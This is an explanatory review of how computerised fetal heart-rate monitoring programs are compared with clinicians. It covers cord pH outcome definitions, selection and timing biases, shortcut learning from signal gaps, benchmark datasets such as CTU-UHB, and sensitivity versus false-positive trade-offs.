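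Causal models try to estimate whether a baby would have been compromised without treatment, and error rates can then be calculated from that outcome instead of the observed one. *FairLogue* (2026), a toolkit for checking whether medical models treat groups of patients fairly, uses error rates defined in this way. If S = 1 means that a method flagged the baby and Y₀ = 1 means that the baby would have been compromised without treatment, sensitivity becomes P(S = 1 | Y₀ = 1) and the false-positive rate becomes P(S = 1 | Y₀ = 0), so a baby who was flagged and then rescued by treatment counts as a detection.

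Nobody observes Y₀ for a treated baby, so researchers must estimate it. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a method for patients who start taking statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. The researchers adjust each patient's risk from the day treatment begins, estimate how long the patient would have gone without illness if untreated, and score the prediction model against these estimated times in the usual way. Another method, inverse probability weighting, represents treated patients by giving more weight to untreated patients who closely resemble them.

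Both methods require information that obstetric records seldom contain. Researchers need to know when staff decided to operate, which the Oxford database did not record, and everything that influenced both that decision and the baby's condition. They also need comparable babies for whom staff did not operate. If staff always operate when the heart rate collapses and stays down, the data contain no such babies, and the model must extrapolate from other cases. Researchers must also define "no treatment", because every baby is eventually born. The alternative to a caesarean now might be another 20 minutes of labour or an open-ended wait for a vaginal birth, and these can lead to very different outcomes.

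### Comparing hospitals and periods

Hospitals differ in how readily they operate, so researchers can estimate how often operations prevent harm by comparing hospitals, without judging individual traces. Suppose two hospitals each deliver 10,000 babies to similar women. One operates for distress in 10% of labours and has 350 compromised babies, and the other operates in 18% and has 310. The second hospital performs 800 more operations and has 40 fewer compromised babies, which suggests that about 5% of the extra operations prevented compromise.

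The comparison works only if the operation rate is the only relevant difference between the hospitals. Differences in staffing, oxytocin use or the mothers' health could each explain a gap of 40 babies, and so could chance at this sample size. The result also applies only to the extra operations, in labours where the hospitals' practices differ. The estimate leaves out clear emergencies, in which both hospitals would operate, although these probably include many of the rescued babies.

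Oxford's figures show how comparisons between periods can mislead. Distress deliveries of babies without severe compromise fell from 17.6% in the 2017 study to 13% in the later group of labours from 2013 to 2018. Severe compromise also fell, from 0.66% of all monitored births in the earlier period to 0.44% in the later one. Fewer operations appear to have gone with fewer severely compromised babies, but the 17.6% comes from births with cord blood results, which include a disproportionate share of operations, and other aspects of care may have changed in the meantime.

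### What randomisation can settle

A randomised trial avoids the paradox by measuring a program's effect on outcomes, so researchers do not have to decide which alarms were correct. If chance decides which women's caregivers see the alarms, the two groups would have had similar outcomes without the program, and any difference beyond chance is the program's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues regard randomised trials as the only data from which ordinary prediction methods can estimate outcomes under a chosen treatment, though they note that trials are often small and have strict entry criteria.

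A trial during labour tests the program together with the staff's response to it. Two large British trials of earlier programs found no improvement in babies' outcomes. But Georgieva, Abry and colleagues point out in a 2019 workshop review, *Computer-based intrapartum fetal monitoring and beyond*, that neither trial specified what staff should do after an alert. Staff may also have learned from the program and applied the lessons to women in the comparison group. To prevent this, the reviewers suggest randomising whole groups of women, such as all those at one hospital.

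A trial could provide some evidence about individual alarms if the program ran for every woman but showed staff no alarms in the comparison group. Researchers could then compare babies whose alarms staff saw with babies whose alarms were only recorded. Fewer compromised babies in the first group would mean that some of the alarms were correct and that staff had acted on them in time. The trial would not show how many babies clinicians rescue unaided, because clinicians in both groups would operate whenever they were worried.

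## Which babies count as compromised and which cases are left out

A detection rate depends on which babies researchers count as compromised. Researchers have defined compromise by a cord pH below 7.05, 7.10, 7.15 or 7.20, a low Apgar score, encephalopathy, or composites such as Oxford's severe compromise. These definitions select different babies, so a program can outperform clinicians under one definition and do worse under another.

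### Where the pH cut-offs come from

Doctors and researchers chose the cut-offs for different purposes. *Sensors for Fetal Hypoxia and Metabolic Acidosis* (2018) traces the pH cut-off of 7.20 to Saling's original work on scalp blood sampling, which proposed intervening in labour when the pH fell below that level. Such a threshold has to leave time before harm sets in, so most babies born at 7.19 are well. A pH below 7.00 is one of the usual criteria for therapeutic hypothermia, which cools a newborn to limit brain injury. *Short-Term Clinical and Biochemical Outcomes of Infants Born After 34 Weeks* (2025) suggests 7.12 for deciding which newborns to watch more closely.

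The 2026 reader study of DeepCTG used a pH cut-off of 7.15. Varisco and colleagues explain that researchers may adopt this cut-off to get enough "acidaemic" cases to train a program, and that it has little clinical relevance. Most studies use 7.05, according to *Open access intrapartum CTG database* (Chudáček, Spilka and colleagues, 2014).

### How much illness goes with each pH level

Denmark measures cord pH after nearly every birth. In *Umbilical Cord pH Levels and Neonatal Morbidity and Mortality*, Andersson, Klingenberg and colleagues (2024) used Danish national registers to follow 340,431 singletons, born at term from 2012 to 2018, for 28 days. They defined severe illness as death, seizures, or treatment with cooling, mechanical ventilation or inhaled nitric oxide.

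| Cord pH | Babies | Severe illness or death | Apgar below 7 at 5 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 7.00 | 1,743 | 171 (9.8%) | 290 (16.6%) |
| 7.00–7.09 | 11,904 | 101 (0.8%) | 330 (2.8%) |
| 7.10–7.19 | 73,244 | 259 (0.4%) | 534 (0.7%) |
| 7.20–7.50 | 253,540 | 576 (0.2%) | 816 (0.3%) |

The risk of severe illness rises steeply only at a pH below 7.00. After adjustment for factors such as gestational age and fever in labour, severe illness was 44 times as common below 7.00 as at 7.20 or above, compared with 3.8 times between 7.00 and 7.09 and 1.6 times between 7.10 and 7.19. The highest figure is partly circular, because the definition of severe illness includes cooling and Danish guidelines use a pH below 7.00 as a criterion for cooling. When the definition leaves out cooling, the figure is still 32.

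Yet 835 of the 1,107 severely ill babies (75%) had a pH of 7.10 or above, because far more babies are born in that range. A program that perfectly identified the babies below 7.10 would have a sensitivity of 100% for acidaemia but only 25% for severe illness, and about 98% of its alarms would be for babies who did not become severely ill. *Can Prenatal Services Learn from Pregnancy Outcomes?* (2026) cites a similar result from 51,519 births, in which more than 75% of the babies with neurological problems had a pH above 7.10. Some of these illnesses have causes other than oxygen shortage in labour, such as infection, so no fetal heart monitor could be expected to detect them all.

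A quarter of the Danish babies had a pH below 7.20, about three times the 7 to 9% that Varisco and colleagues quote. The true share may be higher still, because some samples came from the umbilical vein, where the pH is higher than in the artery. Laboratories can mix up the two vessels, so researchers often accept a result only if the two readings differ by at least 0.02. (Mendis and colleagues give this rule the wrong way round, with the higher pH in the artery.)

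Evidence on lasting harm also points to very low pH values. Zaigham, Källén and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term outcomes after neonatal acidemia*, followed 35,931 births in Malmö for up to 20 years. Children born with a pH below 7.05 had about four times the risk of cerebral palsy and 1.7 times the risk of epilepsy. When the researchers compared thresholds, only a pH below 6.95 was significantly associated with cerebral palsy, epilepsy and intellectual disability. Both findings can be true if most of the excess risk below 7.05 is among the few babies below 6.95.

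A label based only on pH does not distinguish respiratory acidosis from metabolic acidosis. *Systematic Review of Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Spectral Analysis* (2021) states that respiratory acidosis alone has no long-term neurological complications.

### Apgar scores and composite outcomes

Low Apgar scores and low cord pH identify largely different babies. Of the 1,970 Danish babies who scored below 7 at five minutes, only 620 (31%) had a pH below 7.10, and about 95% of the babies with a pH below 7.10 scored 7 or more. *Development and evaluation of deep learning models for cardiotocography interpretation* (Chiou et al., 2025) found that networks performed more consistently with cord pH as the label than with Apgar scores, which depend on the scorer's judgement. Cord pH is therefore a more stable training target, but not necessarily a better measure of harm.

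Some researchers combine pH and Apgar score. An abstract in *Poster Session 1* (2026) counted a baby as affected if its pH was below 7.2 or its one-minute Apgar score was below 7, which includes many healthy babies. Requiring both signs narrows the group. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reports a study in which the risk of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder rose only in children who had both a low Apgar score and a low pH.

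Oxford's "severe compromise" category is closer to the outcomes parents and staff fear, but these outcomes are rare and have mixed causes. Andersson and colleagues note that doctors sometimes cannot tell whether a baby's encephalopathy came from oxygen shortage, an existing frailty or both. If the injury happened before labour, the trace may contain no sign that delivery would help.

### Deciding on delivery is a different task from predicting pH

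An obstetrician considering an operation has to judge whether continuing the labour is more dangerous than ending it now. That depends on the baby's present state, how long the birth is likely to take and the risk of the operation to the mother. If the head is almost out, waiting five minutes may be right, even if the baby is then born with a blood pH of 7.04. If the cervix is only half open and the trace is getting worse, a caesarean may be right while the baby's blood pH is still normal. With a cut-off of 7.05, waiting in the first case counts as a miss and the caesarean in the second as a false alarm.

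Fogelberg and colleagues counted babies as acidaemic below a pH of 7.10 if they were delivered by caesarean in the first stage of labour, and below 7.05 otherwise. The higher threshold partly allows for operations that interrupt a fall in pH, but not for those done before the pH has begun to fall.

A network trained to predict pH below 7.05 has an advantage over clinicians when researchers judge both by that outcome, because clinicians were not trained specifically to predict it. This does not excuse every case that clinicians miss, since preventing severe acidaemia is one of the main purposes of monitoring.

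### Severe compromise without acidaemia

In the 2019 Oxford study, the ranking of the clinicians and the machine-learning tools changed with the outcome used. The multimodal network detected 53% of babies with acidaemia, compared with 31% for the clinicians. The additional test set included 40 babies with severe compromise whose pH was not below 7.05. At the same false-positive rate, OxSys 1.5 detected 45% of these babies, the clinicians 33% and the neural networks about 20%.

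These percentages correspond to about 18, 13 and 8 babies. The clinicians' lead over the networks is only about five babies, which could easily be due to chance. OxSys's lead over the networks is less likely to be due to chance, but OxSys may have had an unfair advantage. The team had tuned its thresholds on Oxford births from 2000 to 2011, which probably included some of the 40 babies, and OxSys used clinical risk factors that the networks did not receive.

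Adding the 40 babies back to the 180 in the main test lowers the network's sensitivity to about 47% and leaves the clinicians' at 31%, so excluding them explains only part of the network's lead. But all 40 had died or been seriously ill, whereas in the 2017 Oxford data at least three-quarters of the babies with a pH below 7.05 had no severe compromise. The Oxford team concluded that its networks were unsuitable for detecting severe injury without acidaemia.

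### Babies without a cord blood result

These comparisons include only babies whose cord pH was measured. Clinicians in Oxford chose when to test, and did so after about 65% of continuously monitored births. The comparisons could therefore leave out acidaemic babies who caused no concern and looked well, each of whom would have counted as a miss for the clinicians.

The size of this effect is unknown. If, for example, 1% of the untested babies had a pH below 7.05 and staff had not operated for distress in any of those cases, the clinicians' sensitivity in 2019 would fall from 31% to about 27%. The network might have missed many of these babies too, since their traces had not alarmed staff.

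Selective testing can also leave out the sickest babies, because staff busy with resuscitation may not take a sample. Even in Denmark, where the policy is to test every baby, cord pH was missing for 19.1% of the babies who died, compared with 5.9% of all babies.

### Leaving out the middle

Babies just above and just below a pH cut-off are hard to tell apart, because a pH of 7.04 differs from one of 7.06 by little more than measurement error, and the traces may look the same. Many researchers therefore drop the borderline cases, which makes the remaining groups easier to separate. For example, Helgason and colleagues (2011), listed in Chudáček and colleagues' review of earlier datasets, compared babies at 7.30 or above with babies at 7.05 or below.

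A test's accuracy can change with the severity of the cases in a sample, which is called a spectrum effect. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate can both change when researchers choose clearer cases or leave out difficult kinds of pregnancy. *Comparison of Four Intrapartum Cardiotocography Classifications for Predicting Neonatal Acidemia at Birth* matched each baby with a pH below 7.00 to one with a pH above 7.00, and excluded pregnancies with suspected growth restriction, insulin-dependent diabetes or pre-eclampsia. Staff may need help most in these pregnancies.

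The main Oxford test of 2019 excluded babies with a pH from 7.05 to just under 7.15, and 845 of them went into the additional set. In the 2017 counts, including the 3,197 babies with mild acidaemia in the unaffected group raises the false-positive rate from 16.3% to 17.2% for clinicians and from 14.4% to 15.9% for OxSys. OxSys's advantage shrinks from 1.9 to 1.3 percentage points because it raised alarms for more of these borderline babies than the clinicians did.

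### One network in four samples

The Oxford team also tested its 2019 network on births at other hospitals, taken from two datasets. The first was SPaM, the workshop collection that DeepCTG's developers also used. Lyon, Brno and Oxford each contributed 100 cases to it, 20 of them with a pH below 7.05, and the team left out the Oxford cases. The second was CTU-UHB, which comes from the hospital that supplied SPaM's Brno cases but shares no births with SPaM.

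| Test births | Babies with pH below 7.05 | Sensitivity at a 15% false-positive rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oxford, main test | 180 of 4,429 | 53% | 0.77 |
| Lyon, SPaM | 20 of 100 | 78% | 0.92 |
| Brno, SPaM | 20 of 100 | 55% | 0.82 |
| Brno, CTU-UHB | 40 of 552 | 58% | 0.81 |

The pH cut-off and the false-positive rate were the same throughout, yet sensitivity ranged from 53% to 78%. With 20 acidaemic babies in each SPaM sample, the gap between Lyon and Brno amounts to four or five babies and could be due to chance. But four older programs also did better in Lyon, where their median sensitivity was 77.5%, compared with 55% in Brno, and their false-positive rate was lower, so the Lyon cases were probably easier.

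Changing the sample from Oxford to Lyon raised the network's sensitivity by 25 percentage points, more than its 22-point lead over the clinicians in Oxford. Comparing the Lyon result with the Oxford clinicians' 31% would more than double that apparent lead. Only the Oxford test scored the network and the delivery records on the same babies.

### The CTU-UHB dataset

Researchers usually test new programs on CTU-UHB because anyone can download it. Varisco and colleagues cite a review of 36 machine-learning studies, of which 22 used CTU-UHB and only four checked their results on an external dataset. New models such as *MIRF-Net* (2026) still rely on CTU-UHB.

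Chudáček and colleagues selected the 552 traces in their dataset from 9,164 recorded in Brno between 2010 and 2012. They included only single babies at 37 weeks or later, without known growth restriction, and only labours with a second stage of 30 minutes or less. They also required a cord pH and a reasonably complete signal. None of the babies had seizures or encephalopathy caused by oxygen shortage, so no result on this dataset can show that a program detects brain injury.

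The selection may also give programs unintended clues. The team added 16 caesareans with a pH of 7.05 or below to increase the number of abnormal cases, and 30 with normal outcomes for comparison. Caesarean births therefore account for 16 of the 44 babies at or below 7.05, compared with 30 of the other 508. A program that only recognised caesareans would have a sensitivity of 36% at a false-positive rate of 6%, about as good as the Oxford network's 33% at 5%. Programs do not normally receive the type of delivery, but a trace that ends before the pushing stage may reveal it. The team also accepted shorter first-stage recordings when the pH was 7.15 or below (30 minutes instead of 40), so the length of a trace gives some information about the outcome. It is unknown whether any published network has used these clues.

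Programs tested on the same dataset are harder to compare when researchers divide it up differently. *A lightweight fetal distress-assisted diagnosis model* keeps all 552 traces, while *Fetal Heart Rate Fragmentation* (2021) keeps only those with less than 15% signal loss in the last hour. Varisco and colleagues describe further versions by the teams of Rivolta, Gatellier and Xiao.

| Study | Traces used | Cut-off | Acidaemic babies |
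|---|---:|---|---:|
| Oxford network, 2019 | 552 | below 7.05 | 40 (7%) |
| *A lightweight fetal distress-assisted diagnosis model* | 552 | 7.05 or below | 44 (8%) |
| Rivolta and colleagues, 2020 | 465 | 7.05 or below | 24 (5%) |
| Gatellier and colleagues, 2021 | 439 | 7.10 or below | 43 (10%) |
| *Fetal Heart Rate Fragmentation* | 246 | 7.15 or below | 39 (16%) |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | 552 | below 7.15 | 113 (20%) |

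When many teams try many designs on the same few dozen acidaemic babies and publish the best, some of the published designs will have fitted peculiarities of those babies. Xiao and colleagues' network had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 74% on CTU-UHB, but 44% and 66% on a private collection of 784 traces.

The ranking of methods can also change from one dataset to another. In *PRISM-CTG*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2026) compared 19 methods for detecting acidosis, training and testing each on CTU-UHB and then separately on 450 births from Paris. Their own model came first on CTU-UHB, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88, and third in Paris, with 0.81. The method that came second on CTU-UHB, with 0.87, fell to 16th in Paris, with 0.69. They held back a fifth of the births for each test, about 110 from CTU-UHB. At a pH cut-off of 7.05, only eight or nine of those babies would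 be acidaemic, so a few unusual traces could change the ranking.

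## How much of the labour the clinician and the model see

The gap between 53% and 31% also depends on timing. A midwife or doctor must judge a trace while there is still time to help the baby, without knowing whether the birth is 20 minutes or six hours away. The 2019 Oxford network used the last hour of each recording, which researchers can identify only after the labour. In the Oxford archive, 86% of recordings ran to within ten minutes of the birth, so most of the network's scores are for babies who were about to be born anyway.

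### What the last hour is worth

The Oxford team also trained versions of the network on separate stages of labour and tested each on the births with a recording of that stage.

| Part of the trace | Test births | Sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate | Sensitivity at a 15% false-positive rate | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Last 60 minutes of the recording | 4,429 | 32% | 53% | 0.77 |
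| Last 30 minutes of the second stage | 3,138 | 22% | 43% | 0.71 |
| Last 60 minutes of the first stage | 4,177 | 17% | 33% | 0.65 |

When the network is given the trace from the end of the first stage, its lead over the clinicians' 31% shrinks from 22 percentage points to two. This does not show that they perform equally well, because the rows cover different subsets of births and the clinicians' figure covers the whole labour, including forceps and vacuum births in the second stage. Some babies cope well until the mother starts pushing and only then become acidaemic. Nobody could identify these babies from a first-stage trace, but the clinicians could still notice them during the second stage.

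Counting only first-stage decisions would lower both the clinicians' detection rate and their false-positive rate. Any operation in the first stage is a caesarean, and Georgieva and colleagues counted 906 caesareans for distress among the 18,793 normal births in their 2017 data, or 4.8%. The closer match is therefore the network's result at a false-positive rate of 5%, where it detected 17% of acidaemic babies. The published tables do not show how many acidaemic babies had a caesarean for distress. If caesareans made up 30% of the distress deliveries in that group, as they did among normal births, clinicians detected about 9% of the acidaemic babies by caesarean. They would have detected more than the network only if caesareans made up more than about 55% of those deliveries.

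Even the first-stage result relies on some hindsight, because for a woman who had a caesarean before her cervix was fully open, the last hour of the first stage is the hour before the operation. About 29% of the recordings had no second-stage signal. The Oxford team attributed this to caesareans, but only 17% of the women in the 2017 data had one, so some recordings probably stopped early for other reasons.

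A cleaner way to measure the value of the last hour is to keep the babies the same and shorten the trace. Mendis, Palaniswami and colleagues did this in *Rapid detection of fetal compromise using input length invariant deep learning* (2024), using the Czech CTU-UHB dataset, in which 40 babies had a pH below 7.05. They trained their own network, FHR-LINet, and a copy of the Oxford design on the last hour of the trace, and then on the first 45 or 30 minutes of that hour. At a false-positive rate of 15%, FHR-LINet's sensitivity fell from 52% with the full hour to 39.5% with 45 minutes and 28.5% with 30. The Oxford copy's sensitivity fell from 45.5% to 34.5% and 27.5%.

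Without the final half-hour of the trace, both networks detected at least two-fifths fewer acidaemic babies, although the exact reductions are uncertain because there were only 40 such babies. Part of the reduction is unavoidable, since a baby who becomes acidaemic in the last 20 minutes may have a normal trace before that.

### The interval between alarm and birth

The alarm-to-delivery interval is the time from a program's alarm to the birth. A doctor can use forceps within minutes if the baby's head is low, but a caesarean takes longer to arrange, so the interval needs to be longer. The published results for OxSys 1.5 require an interval of at least 15 minutes.

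Georgieva and her co-authors also tested other minimum warning times, from zero to 60 minutes. In the first stage of labour, OxSys would have performed about as well with a 60-minute minimum. In the second stage, only 45% of its alarms came at least 45 minutes before birth, and 25% at least an hour before. This drop is partly because the second stage often lasts less than an hour.

About 40% of OxSys's alarms for severely compromised babies (roughly 32 babies) and 20% of those for moderately compromised babies (roughly 44) came more than five hours before birth. These alarms would be the most valuable if the babies were already injured or weakening. But some may have marked a passing disturbance hours before unrelated trouble began, and those would still count as detections.

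Continuous monitoring also gives a program more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a network with a false-positive rate of 15% reads each hour of an eight-hour labour separately. If the results were independent, it would flag 73% of healthy babies at least once (1 − 0.85⁸). Successive hours from one baby resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 15%. The 2019 network's false-positive rate applies to a single reading at the end of labour, whereas OxSys's 14.4% already covers the whole recording up to the last 15 minutes.

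### The first minutes of monitoring

Asfaw and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 3.1% for clinicians in the first two hours of labour, compared with 2.4% for a network that read only the first 20 minutes of usable trace. Both had a false-positive rate of 0.4%.

Both figures are based on very few detections. The clinicians detected five of the 167 severely compromised babies in the data of Lovers and colleagues, which is 3.0%. The published 3.1% comes from dividing by 162, which leaves out the five detected babies. The network's test set had 68 severely compromised babies, and 2.4% of 68 is fewer than two, so one more detection would have put the network ahead. The network's sensitivity of 20% at a false-positive rate of 5% is more informative, but there is no figure for clinicians at that rate.

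Clinicians' detections also continue to accumulate after the two-hour limit. Within five hours, staff had performed caesareans for presumed compromise on the mothers of 12 of the 167 babies (7.2%), at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. By the end of labour the number was 31 (19%), and another 62 babies had been delivered by forceps or vacuum. Monitoring also starts at different points relative to labour. Lovers and colleagues found that 90% of the recordings began between 10 hours before labour started and 6.5 hours after.

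### Programs that follow the labour as it unfolds

Convolutional networks usually need an input of fixed length because their final layers expect a set number of values. FHR-LINet averages each feature over time before those layers, so it can process a trace of any length. Mendis and colleagues gave it the first 15 minutes of the last hour, then the first 20, and so on until it raised an alarm or the hour ended. At a false-positive rate of 15%, it detected 56.5% of the acidaemic babies. Its alarms came after 45 minutes on average, which they describe as cutting detection time by about 25% compared with the Oxford network.

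That comparison is weak because the Oxford network's 60 minutes is the length of trace its design requires, not a measured time. FHR-LINet's time is also counted from an hour before the recording ends, a moment staff cannot recognise during labour. Its alarms came rather late in that hour, since alarms spread evenly over the ten possible times would average 37.5 minutes. The recordings stop up to 30 minutes before birth, so an alarm at 45 minutes would leave staff between 15 and 45 minutes to act. FHR-LINet's average also combines correct and false alarms. A much simpler model that used only the baseline heart rate raised its alarms after 28 minutes on average, but detected only 39.5% of the acidaemic babies. Mendis and colleagues did not test FHR-LINet on earlier hours of labour, where it would have had more opportunities for false alarms.

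Studies of longer recordings suggest why a program fitted to the last hour of labour may fail earlier on. In their 2025 study of the last 12 hours of labour, Vargas-Calixto and colleagues measured how long the heart rate spent in decelerations in each 20-minute stretch. Three hours before birth, a threshold of 250 seconds separated healthy babies from those with encephalopathy, but one hour before birth it was no longer useful. The same amount of time in decelerations can therefore mean different things at different points in labour, and when a program is used on the ward, the time of birth is not yet known.

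Vargas-Calixto, Kuzniewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Time-surrogate variables enhance the association between cardiotocographic features and intrapartum hypoxic-ischemic encephalopathy*, looked for a substitute that staff would know at the time. They analysed up to 72 hours of trace from 174,186 Californian births, 304 of them followed by encephalopathy, and calculated how much each feature of the trace reduced uncertainty about the baby's outcome. Taking account of the time since labour began increased that reduction by more than 20% for the ten most informative baseline features, in both vaginal births and caesareans. The total time spent in contractions worked about as well but is harder to track. The study measured association, so it gives no detection rate to compare with the clinicians'.

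Two conference abstracts describe programs that cover the whole labour. Silva, Qezelbash-Chamak and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Intrapartum FHRT Analysis*, moved a window along the entire trace to identify babies who needed cooling. All the babies, including the comparison group, had a cord pH below 7.15 and went to intensive care, so the study cannot show how often the program would raise an alarm in a healthy labour. An abstract in *Poster Session 2* (2026) is closer to a fair comparison with clinicians. It covers 37,522 deliveries, 342 of them with encephalopathy, and sets the classifiers' false-positive rate to match the observed rate of emergency caesareans. Encephalopathy was about six times as common in this sample as in ordinary births, which would inflate the share of alarms that are correct.

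### What staff know besides the trace

Staff at the bedside also know the colour of the waters, the mother's temperature, any concern about the baby's growth, and how fast the cervix is opening. This information can lead them to decide early to operate. All five severely compromised babies born by caesarean within two hours of the start of monitoring had thick meconium. Lovers and colleagues found that thick meconium and low birth weight were both more common in severely compromised babies, whether they were born soon after monitoring began or later.

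OxSys uses two clinical risk factors, while the 2019 Oxford network, the early-labour network and FHR-LINet use none. A network that beats clinicians on the ward has therefore done so with less information than they had, which counts in its favour. People who read stored traces for researchers usually get a few lines of history at most, so a network that beats them may have done so because they lacked facts they would normally rely on.

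Old records can also give a program or a reader information that isn't available during labour, such as birth weight. Atar and colleagues report in another *Poster Session 2* abstract that ultrasound in the week before delivery identified only 51% of the babies who were born small for their gestational age. A program given the birth weight can also identify the babies that ultrasound missed. The readers in the 2026 DeepCTG experiment had the birth weight too.

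### How a trace can reveal an intervention

A network may learn what researchers call a shortcut, predicting the outcome from signs that staff have already intervened. Staff often disconnect the monitor when they take a woman to theatre for a caesarean, which probably explains why only vaginal births met the signal requirement of Breda and colleagues. If researchers line up recordings by the time of birth, a gap at the end can reveal a caesarean. Lining them up by the end of the recording, as the Oxford team did, removes the gap, but a missing pushing stage and the length of the recording remain as clues, as already described for CTU-UHB. The Oxford team filled the missing start of short recordings with zeros, which a network can easily detect.

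A network that recognises an operation is relying on the clinicians' judgement that one was needed. If it only identified deliveries for distress, it would score the same as the clinicians, so this shortcut alone cannot explain the 2019 network's 53%. It could, however, add to what the network learned from the heart rate. The clue would be missing on the ward, because the program would have to raise its alarm before anyone had decided to operate.

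Lost signal is another possible shortcut. In CTU-UHB, 59% of the recordings from unaffected babies had lost less than a fifth of their signal, compared with 32% of those from acidaemic babies. A rule that flagged every recording with at least a fifth of its signal missing would have a sensitivity of 68% and a false-positive rate of 41% without using the heart rate. FHR-LINet could learn such a rule because its developers left gaps longer than 15 seconds as zeros. The network in the 2019 Oxford test flagged 9% of healthy babies with the cleanest signals and 37% of those with the poorest, at the same alarm threshold.

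The link between gaps and outcome can also reverse. In the 2025 Californian study, babies with encephalopathy had more usable trace than healthy babies throughout the last 12 hours. Vargas-Calixto and colleagues suggest that worried staff improving the monitoring, and longer labours, may have contributed. A network that had learned from the Czech births to treat gaps as a danger sign could perform badly on the Californian births.

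Asfaw and colleagues checked for this shortcut by correlating their network's predictions with the amount of lost signal and the number, length and position of the gaps. The correlations were weak, between 0.05 and 0.14. Their network also had fewer clues to the type of delivery, because it used only the start of the recording. But the correlations tested each property separately, and a network could combine several.

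A more demanding test is to train a second model without the heart rate, using only the other information, such as the length of the recording, the pattern of gaps and whether there is a pushing stage. If that model predicts acidaemia nearly as well as the network, the network may be using the same clues. Researchers can also keep the gaps but replace the heart rate with a constant value. The network should then do no better than guessing.

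Researchers can test whether a network relies on signs of an operation by calculating its ROC curve separately for caesareans, forceps or vacuum births, and spontaneous births. If it mainly recognises the type of delivery, its accuracy will fall sharply within each group. The 2019 Oxford paper gives results by stage of labour and signal quality, but not by type of delivery. The most direct remedy would be to end each caesarean recording when staff decided to operate and cut the other recordings at comparable points, but the Oxford database does not contain the time of that decision.

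## Comparing detection rates at different false-positive rates

A method can reach any sensitivity if it raises enough alarms. Someone who flagged every baby would detect all the compromised ones, and someone who flagged 31% of babies at random would detect about 31% of the compromised ones. The Oxford clinicians' 31% sensitivity shows skill only because they flagged a smaller share of the unaffected babies, about 15%.

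Clinicians' yes-or-no decisions give a single operating point, but a program's developers can choose which point on its ROC curve to report. Two published sensitivities may therefore differ only because they were measured at different false-positive rates.

### The positive likelihood ratio

The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. It shows how many times more often a method flags a compromised baby than an unaffected one, and random flagging has a ratio of 1. In the 2017 Oxford data, staff operated for distress on 31.0% of moderately compromised babies and 16.3% of normal ones, a ratio of 1.9.

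Multiplying the odds of compromise before a flag by the ratio gives the odds after it, so the ratio also shows how much a flag changes the risk. If 1 baby in 100 is compromised, the odds before a flag are 1 to 99. A flag with a ratio of 1.9 raises the risk from 1% to about 1.9%, and a flag with a ratio of 1.2 raises it to about 1.2%.

Georgieva and colleagues compared OxSys with STAN, a commercial system that adds the baby's electrocardiogram to the CTG. In a separate study of more than 8,000 deliveries, STAN detected 44.4% of babies with a cord pH below 7.05, while OxSys detected 37.3% in Oxford. But STAN also flagged 19.2% of the other babies, compared with 16.1% for OxSys, so the ratio of detection rate to false-positive rate was 2.3 for both systems.

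The ratio does not measure overall skill, because it changes along a single curve. These are the 2019 Oxford network's results on its main test set:

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 32% | 6.4 |
| 10% | 44% | 4.4 |
| 15% | 53% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 58% | 2.9 |

A tool with a strict threshold flags only the most alarming traces, so a larger share of its flags are correct. Likewise, a clinician who acts only on the most obvious emergencies can have a high ratio of correct to false alarms and still miss most of the compromised babies.

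### Clinicians' figures side by side

The next table brings together clinicians' results from delivery records, reader studies and guidelines. The ratios come from the percentages shown.

| Source | What counts as a flag | Compromised / unaffected babies | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Georgieva and colleagues, 2017 | Distress delivery | 187 severe / 18,793 | 38.0% | 16.3% | 2.3 |
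| Georgieva and colleagues, 2017 | Distress delivery | 613 moderate / 18,793 | 31.0% | 16.3% | 1.9 |
| Oxford test set, 2019 | Distress delivery | 180, pH below 7.05 / 4,249 | 31% | about 15% | 2.1 |
| Campbell and colleagues | Distress delivery | 101 severe / about 22,700 | 38% | 13% | 2.9 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Trace abnormal | 35 encephalopathy / 105 | 75% | 33% | 2.3 |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Immediate action | 35 encephalopathy / 105 | 41% | 13% | 3.2 |
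| Japanese study, 2025 | Asphyxia predicted | 31, pH below 7.1 or low Apgar score / 458 | 22.6% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Nine Czech obstetricians | Low pH predicted | 50, pH below 7.15 / 50 | 43% | 32% | 1.3 |
| Ben M’Barek and colleagues, 2024 | Low pH predicted | 50, pH below 7.15 / 50 | about 53% | 37% | 1.4 |
| Ben M’Barek and colleagues, 2026, unassisted | Low pH predicted | 50, pH below 7.15 / 50 | 49.3% | 41.3% | 1.2 |
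| Fogelberg and colleagues, FIGO 2015 | Pathological | 364, pH below 7.05 or 7.10 / 728 | 50.8% | 7.4% | 6.9 |
| Fogelberg and colleagues, FIGO 2015 | Pathological or suspicious | 364, pH below 7.05 or 7.10 / 728 | 92.9% | 63.7% | 1.5 |
| Fogelberg and colleagues, NICE 2022 | Pathological | 364, pH below 7.05 or 7.10 / 728 | 87.4% | 29.4% | 3.0 |
| Kling and colleagues, FIGO 2015 | Pathological | 38, pH below 7.10 / 535 | 42% | 10% | 4.2 |
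| Kling and colleagues, NICE 2022 | Pathological | 38, pH below 7.10 / 535 | 92% | 37% | 2.5 |

Rows can be ranked only when they concern the same births and outcome, and even then ranking by the ratio alone can be misleading. In the study by Fogelberg and colleagues, FIGO's ratio for pathological traces is more than twice NICE's. If staff using FIGO's rules also acted on a random 39% of the suspicious traces, their false-positive rate would match NICE's 29%, and they would detect about 67% of the acidaemic babies. NICE's rules detected 87%, so at that false-positive rate they do better on these births despite their lower ratio.

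Comparisons across studies are much weaker because the control groups can differ. The FIGO guideline's sensitivity of 50.8% at a false-positive rate of 7.4% looks better than the 44% at 10% of Oxford's deep-learning network. However, the Swedish controls used for the FIGO figures all had Apgar scores of at least 9 at five and ten minutes, and Oxford's normal group had no such requirement. Healthier controls probably have calmer traces, which would lower the guideline's false-positive rate.

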